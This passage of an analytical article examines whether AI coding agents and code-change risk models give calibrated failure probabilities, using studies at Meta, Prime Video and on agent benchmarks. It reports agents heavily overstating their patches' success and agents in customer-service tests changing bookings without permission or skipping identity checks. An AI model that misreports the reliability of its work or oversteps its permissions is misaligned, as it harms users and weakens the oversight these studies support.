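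Correcting a miscalibrated agent's forecasts is better than adjusting the threshold to compensate, because the adjusted threshold can become wrong when costs change. With $50 reviews, the company could reduce its costs from $500,000 to $203,000 by acting only on B's forecasts above 1%. If the price of a review later fell to $5, the company should review all 10,000 changes for $50,000, but the adjusted threshold would still select only the 100 risky ones, at a total cost of $198,500. Correcting B's forecasts from 0.4% to 0.1% would give the right decision at both prices.

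## What studies of agents and code changes have measured

Researchers have measured the calibration of agents' forecasts of their own success on benchmark tasks, but at failure rates far above 0.2%. Companies have built risk models for real code changes, which rarely fail, but their studies mostly measure how well a model ranks changes by risk.

### Agents judging their own patches

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, the source of the Gemini result mentioned at the start, tested three coding models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix or extend real software. Solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files and are graded by running tests. After each task, a second agent running on the same model read the finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. This agent could look through the code but not run it.

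| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast of success | Observed/expected failures | AUC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 2.4 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 3.4 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 1.9 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The last column shows the score from predicting the model's success rate for every task. All three models scored much worse.

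Seeing the patch may even have made the agents worse at telling successes from failures. AUC was higher for every model when the agents made their forecasts before any work had begun, at 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. But the intervals are wide. GPT's 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the task and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so the difference could be chance. In one task, an agent first gave a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the right setting without outside documentation. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading a plausible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

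Forecasts made partway through a task were no more informative. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but the drop was similar for tasks Claude later solved and those it did not. Agreement between models was also a poor guide to accuracy. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

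Agents that understate the risk of common failures could still overstate the risk of an outage. Before starting work, Gemini forecast a 99% chance of success on average, which implies a 1% chance of failure, but the actual failure rate was 78%. If it gave the same forecast for code changes that cause outages 0.2% of the time, it would overstate the risk fivefold because the base rate is so much lower.

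### Looking for bugs, or just recalibrating

The researchers also told the reviewing agent to search for bugs before it gave a probability. This reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and raised the cost of a GPT review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one task where the patch failed, the ordinary reviewer had given the one-line addition an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

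A prompt like this can help by lowering every forecast, which improves calibration when the forecasts are too high, or by lowering forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones. It lowered GPT's forecasts about equally, by 11 percentage points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that didn't. Claude's forecasts fell by 8 and 16 points and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that those two models found real faults, though the difference between working and failing patches wasn't statistically significant for either model.

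Platt scaling, which fits the recalibration line described earlier and replaces each forecast with the value on the line, worked better for GPT. It reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary forecasts to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. The 0.01 is almost certainly too low. A forecaster that correctly gave every task a 35% chance would still have an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks through luck alone, so the researchers probably fitted the line to the same tasks they used to measure the error. Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking of the forecasts as long as the line slopes upwards. The AUC therefore stays at 0.58, so the recalibrated forecasts must mostly be close to 35% and are little help in choosing which patches to check.

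Recalibration requires data that includes failures, and this study had at least 65 per model. At Meta's outage rate, a sample of 100 changes has an 82% chance of containing no outages, and a line fitted to a sample with no outages would predict a risk of practically zero for every change.

### Training an agent on how its attempts end

A developer can reward an agent for making good forecasts instead of correcting them afterwards. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent made six attempts at each task. At every step, it chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. It earned the usual reward for finishing the task, plus a Brier-type reward for each stated confidence, scored against the outcome of that attempt.

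Hathidara tried four versions of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before, roughly one in five. A control version that rewarded only using the correct answer format left ECE at 0.43.

Hathidara points out that most of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed attempts take more steps than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to an attempt that succeeded. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, which is still 1.4 to 2.9 times too high. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.054. The four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the best agent's score was about 18% lower (better) than the constant forecast's, and the worst agent's was about the same.

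Part of the remaining error may come from the reward itself. One version added a small bonus, 0.4*c*(1 − *c*) for a stated confidence *c*, to keep the agent from always answering 0% or 100%. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is then highest at

*c* = (*p* + 0.2) / 1.4.

An agent certain that it will fail therefore does best by stating 14%. An agent that knew every true chance would average 18% on these steps, which would give an ECE of about 0.13. The agent trained with this bonus had an ECE of 0.115. An error of this size is tolerable in ALFWorld. But if a company used the same bonus to train forecasts of outages, an agent that believed the risk was 0.2% would do best by stating 14%.

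The training did improve the ranking somewhat, raising AUC over the first three steps of each attempt from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. To find out where the gain came from, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. The trained agents were not detectably better than the untrained one on this comparison. They had learned which tasks they tend to fail, but not how to tell which attempts at a task were going wrong. A coding agent with the same limits might learn that database migrations are riskier than edits to comments without being able to identify the faulty migration. In a second game, TextWorld, the agent did improve a little at telling attempts apart.

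In a separate experiment, Hathidara compared six forms of reward on recorded sessions from WebShop, a simulated online shop. Three were proper scores, and a fourth, the plain difference between confidence and outcome, was improper. Of the other two, one rewarded only the order of the forecasts and the other rewarded decisions. AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.88 across the six, with overlapping intervals, and was slightly higher for the plain difference (0.839) than for the log score (0.828). Without any reward for confidence, AUC was 0.56.

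AUC measures only ranking, so this comparison can't show whether properness matters for producing correct probabilities. The choice of reward would also matter more for rare failures, where the plain difference favours forecasts of 0%.

### Benchmark averages and rare harm

Rabanser and colleagues converted their measures to scores from 0 to 1, using 1 minus ECE for calibration and 1 minus the Brier score for overall predictability. This scale is reasonable for benchmark tasks that agents often fail, but if only 0.2% of actions failed, an agent that always predicted success would score 0.998 on both.

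They also had a language model check transcripts of the customer-service tasks for violations, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. They left this score out of their overall reliability average because violations are "a tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would lose very little in an average. If the four parts of reliability counted equally, such an agent would lose a quarter of a percentage point.

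Reporting safety separately makes that loss easier to see, but the safety score is still an average. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks and one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% both score 0.99. The benchmark is also too small to reveal rare violations. Each agent attempted the 26 customer-service tasks five times, and an agent with a 0.2% chance of a serious violation per attempt would have a 77% chance of completing all 130 attempts without one.

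These results also do not show whether agents can foresee the harm they cause. The agents rated their confidence after each task, and the researchers compared those ratings with success on the task, not with violations. An agent could be rightly confident that it had issued a refund without knowing that it had skipped the identity check.

The study also gives an example of how bad labels distort calibration. An agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most.

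This is the most current of the agent studies here, with 15 models that run up to mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Calibration also looks best in this study, so the finding of extreme overconfidence in the three coding models may already be partly out of date.

### What Meta's risk scores imply

Abreu and colleagues tested their models on 181,052 changes at Meta, 305 of which caused a severe fault. They trained the models only on earlier changes, as a company would have to in practice. The best model was a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on past code changes. Blocking the 10% of changes it rated riskiest would have caught 42.3% of the faults, compared with 27.9% for the simpler statistical model that Meta was using. With 305 faults, each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the improvement is probably real. The improvement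 was similar in a second part of the company, where the two models caught 39.4% and 26.3% of 160 faults.

Liu and colleagues summarise this result as catching over 40% of outages by blocking the riskiest 10% of changes. Yet only 0.7% of the blocked changes would have caused a fault, since 10% of the test changes is 18,105 and 42.3% of the faults is 129.

Abreu and colleagues also give the share of faults caught when blocking 5% and 50% of changes. From these figures it is possible to work out the failure rate in four bands:

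| Changes, by risk score | Number of changes | Severe faults | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,053 | 80 | 0.88% | 0.70% to 1.10% |
| Next 5% | 9,052 | 49 | 0.54% | 0.40% to 0.72% |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 141 | 0.19% | 0.16% to 0.23% |
| Safest 50% | 90,526 | 35 | 0.04% | 0.03% to 0.05% |

The model discriminates well. Changes in the top band fail about 23 times as often as those in the bottom half, and the four bands together imply an AUC of roughly 0.76. Based on the table, an agent that ranks changes about this well would be calibrated only if its forecasts for the riskiest twentieth of changes averaged about 0.9%. If it gave those changes a 20% risk, its forecasts would be more than 20 times too high, even though it had picked out the right changes.

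Even in the riskiest band, the average failure rate is just below the 1% threshold used earlier for a $200 precaution. For a $50 precaution the threshold is 0.25%, so the precaution would be worthwhile for the top two bands but not the third. A capture rate alone isn't enough to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, because it doesn't measure how many of the blocked changes would have failed.

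Neither paper checks whether the scores are correct as probabilities. Abreu and colleagues name a single measure, the share of faults caught, which depends only on how the scores rank the changes. They also trained on data enriched with failures, so a score of 0.3 can't be read as a 30% risk.

Adams and colleagues use the word "calibration" to mean adjusting a cut-off in their account of RADAR, Meta's automatic review system. Meta had let the safest 25% of changes pass the risk check, and raised this to 50%. The system expresses risk as a percentile, which can't be miscalibrated in the usual sense because half of all changes always fall below the median, however dangerous they are. In describing the risk score, they give the example of catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of all changes. At a base rate of 0.2%, only 1.2% of the flagged changes would cause an incident.

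RADAR also uses past outcomes directly. Before it can merge changes from one of Meta's automated coding routines without human review, the routine must have merged some minimum number of changes and gone 60 days without a production incident. A higher minimum would make this record stronger evidence of safety. By the rule of three, even 300 changes without an incident are compatible with a risk of 1% per change, about five times Meta's usual outage rate.

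Because false alarms are common, engineers want to know why the system flagged their change. Liu and colleagues tried highlighting the parts of a change to which the model paid most attention. In 54% of the changes that had caused outages, two highlighted blocks of code covered the lines that experts blamed. An engineer using the highlights had to read about 26% of the changed lines. Highlighting may help engineers find a fault, but it doesn't make the model's score a probability.

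### Prime Video's higher failure rate

*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* reports much better results than Meta's. Its best model flagged 79% of the changes that had caused incidents at Prime Video, and 93% of the changes it flagged had caused one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six labelled examples in its prompt, flagged 78% of the harmful changes, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were harmful.

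The failure rate accounts for much of the gap with Meta. Of the 2,980 changes in the data, 149 were harmful. That is exactly 5%, about 25 times Meta's rate. The researchers chose that proportion to match their estimate for all production changes, so the sample doesn't independently confirm the estimate. They began with 377 reports of incidents caused by changes. If those were all the incidents in the period, a 5% rate would imply only about 7,500 changes, which seems low for a large streaming service, so the estimate may apply only to some of Prime Video's software.

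The results can be converted to Meta's base rate by assuming that each model would catch the same share of harmful changes and wrongly flag the same share of harmless ones.

| Model | Harmless changes wrongly flagged | Flagged changes that are harmful, at a 5% base rate | The same, at a 0.2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained model (XGBoost) | 0.3% | 93% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples | 22% | 16% | 0.7% |

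At Meta's failure rate, Claude's warnings would be right about as often as those of Meta's own model. Claude would catch 78% of the failures by flagging 22% of changes, while Meta's model flags 10%.

The trained model was correct in 32% of its warnings, compared with 12% for a logistic regression model. The 32% figure rests on about nine false alarms, though it would be remarkable if it held up. The researchers also tested the model by cross-validation, which mixes older and newer changes, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was predicting. The result needs confirming on later changes, and the researchers plan to run the model alongside real deployments without acting on its warnings.

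They didn't measure calibration either. They flagged any change with a score above 0.2 because that cut-off gave the best F score, the measure that Assel and Vickers criticised. If the scores were true probabilities, a cut-off of 0.2 would be right for a company where an incident costs five times as much as a review, but most outages cost far more than that.

### A direct test of calibration in code-change models

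Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, checked the calibration of three published models that predict whether a code change contains a defect. They tested the models on two open-source projects, Qt and OpenStack.

| Model | ECE on Qt (8% of changes defective) | ECE on OpenStack (13% defective) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT (neural network) | 0.33 | 0.35 |
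| CodeBERT4JIT (language model) | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| LApredict (logistic regression on lines added) | 0.03 | 0.09 |

ECE can't exceed the average forecast plus the failure rate, so DeepJIT's forecasts on Qt must have averaged at least about 25%, three times the share of changes that were defective. The simplest model had the lowest error but isn't necessarily the most useful, since a model that gave every Qt change an 8% risk would have had an even lower error. An ECE of 0.03 is more than a third of the defect rate and 15 times the outage rate at Meta.

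Shahini and colleagues then tried to recalibrate the forecasts. Platt scaling helped the two worse models a lot and LApredict very little. Temperature scaling gave mixed results. It multiplies every forecast's log-odds by the same number, so it can make forecasts more or less extreme but cannot move one across 50%. Platt scaling can also shift all the forecasts up or down, which is necessary when a model has the wrong base rate. For outages this shift would be the most important part of the correction, because a model trained on a balanced sample has a base rate hundreds of times too high.

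The study shows that a model can classify code changes reasonably well and still produce probabilities that are wrong by a factor of three. But it looked at defects, which are far more common than outages, so it can't show how large the errors would be at a probability of 0.2%.

### Failure risk and the value of intervening

To decide whether to review a change, a company may need to know how likely a reviewer is to catch the fault, as well as the correct probability of failure. Suppose two changes each have a 2% risk of a $20,000 failure, and a review costs $200. The first change may contain a logic error, which a reviewer would catch 80% of the time. The second may contain a fault that appears only under full load, which a reviewer would catch 5% of the time. Reviewing the first change prevents $320 in losses on average (0.02 × 0.8 × $20,000), which is more than the review costs, but reviewing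 the second prevents only $20. If the company knows only that reviews catch 42.5% of such faults on average, it will expect each review to prevent $170 in losses and will review neither change.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters for agents. At any point in a task, their system could let the agent continue, hand the task to a stronger solver or quit. A failure forecast estimates only how likely the agent is to fail if it continues, but the right choice also depends on whether the stronger solver could still complete the task.

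Ordinary records can't settle this, because they contain the outcome of only one of the options. Zhang and colleagues therefore replayed tasks from saved states:

1. They recorded the agent attempting a task.
2. They chose a point in the attempt and rebuilt the situation by repeating the same actions in a fresh copy of the environment, keeping the copy only if every step matched the original.
3. From that point they ran each option to the end.
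4. They gave each option a value. In ALFWorld, success was worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small charges for a handoff and for each step.

Comparing the results gives the regret of a decision rule, which is the average value it loses by not choosing the best option at each point. The replays are needed only to train and test the rule. In use, the rule takes the attempt so far as input and selects one option.

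In ALFWorld, a model trained to predict failure did so fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. When it predicted a failure risk above 70%, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting was the best choice 48% of the time. The two kinds of cases were mixed at every level of predicted risk, so no cut-off could separate them.

Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. The scaling kept the confidence values in the same order, so once the researchers had chosen new cut-offs, the rule made the same decisions as before. Isotonic regression raised the trained failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462, because it gave the same value to cases that the score had previously kept apart.

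Training the model to predict the value of a handoff instead of failure did help. With the same inputs and the same type of model, this change cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. Zhang and colleagues then took a rule trained on these outcomes and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger solver.

| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks solved | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
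| Always hand over | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Decide by forecast of failure | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Decide by learned value of each option | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |

The last rule solved more tasks with fewer handoffs. Its absolute score was not impressive, since quitting every task at the first opportunity would have scored −0.01. Its advantage also depends on having a useful intervention available. On two sets of question-answering tasks, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer, the gains were small, and the interval for one set included zero.

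Calibration can still be useful for decisions. The result about recalibration assumes that someone can look at past outcomes and pick the best cut-off for whatever scale the forecasts use. That is easy with hundreds of failures, but a company with 20 outages has to work out a cut-off from its costs instead. A cut-off of 1% is then right only if forecasts of 1% are followed by failure 1% of the time. Calibration makes the forecast comparable with the threshold given earlier, *K*/(*eL*). Zhang and colleagues show that *e*, the share of failures that the precaution prevents, can vary so much from case to case that an average is a poor guide.

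Estimating *e* by replay would take far more runs for rare failures than it did in ALFWorld, where one run per option was usually enough. Repeating the ALFWorld runs five times from 72 saved points changed the best option at only 4% of those points. Detecting at two standard errors that a precaution cuts the risk of an outage from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 12,000 runs with the precaution and 12,000 without, all from the same saved state. A company would also have to restore the databases, traffic and outside services that the change would interact with. It would be easier to plant known faults and count how many of each type a review catches, though the planted faults would need to resemble real ones.

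### Forecasts and production incidents

Recent preprints do not appear to include any study that scores agents' own forecasts against production incidents. Two come close from different directions.

Coding agents commonly cause trouble by changing one piece of software safely but breaking another that depends on it. In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict which other components a change will break, using the results of running the software as labels. They sampled several predictions for each change and turned them into a probability of breakage for each component. These probabilities forecast a side effect rather than success on the task. However, the outcome is a breakage in a test run, and expressing a risk as low as 0.2% with this method takes at least 500 samples.

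*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked the real outcomes of 37,623 proposed changes from five commercial coding agents and comparable human developers through review, merging and 90 days of maintenance. A data set like this would be suitable for testing calibration if it also included a forecast logged before each merge. If all the changes had merged and 0.2% had caused outages, there would have been about 75 failures, enough to measure the overall ratio of observed to expected failures to within about 25%. If those failures were divided equally among the five agents and the human group, each would have only 12 or 13, and an agent's forecasts would have to be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 for the error to be clearly detectable.
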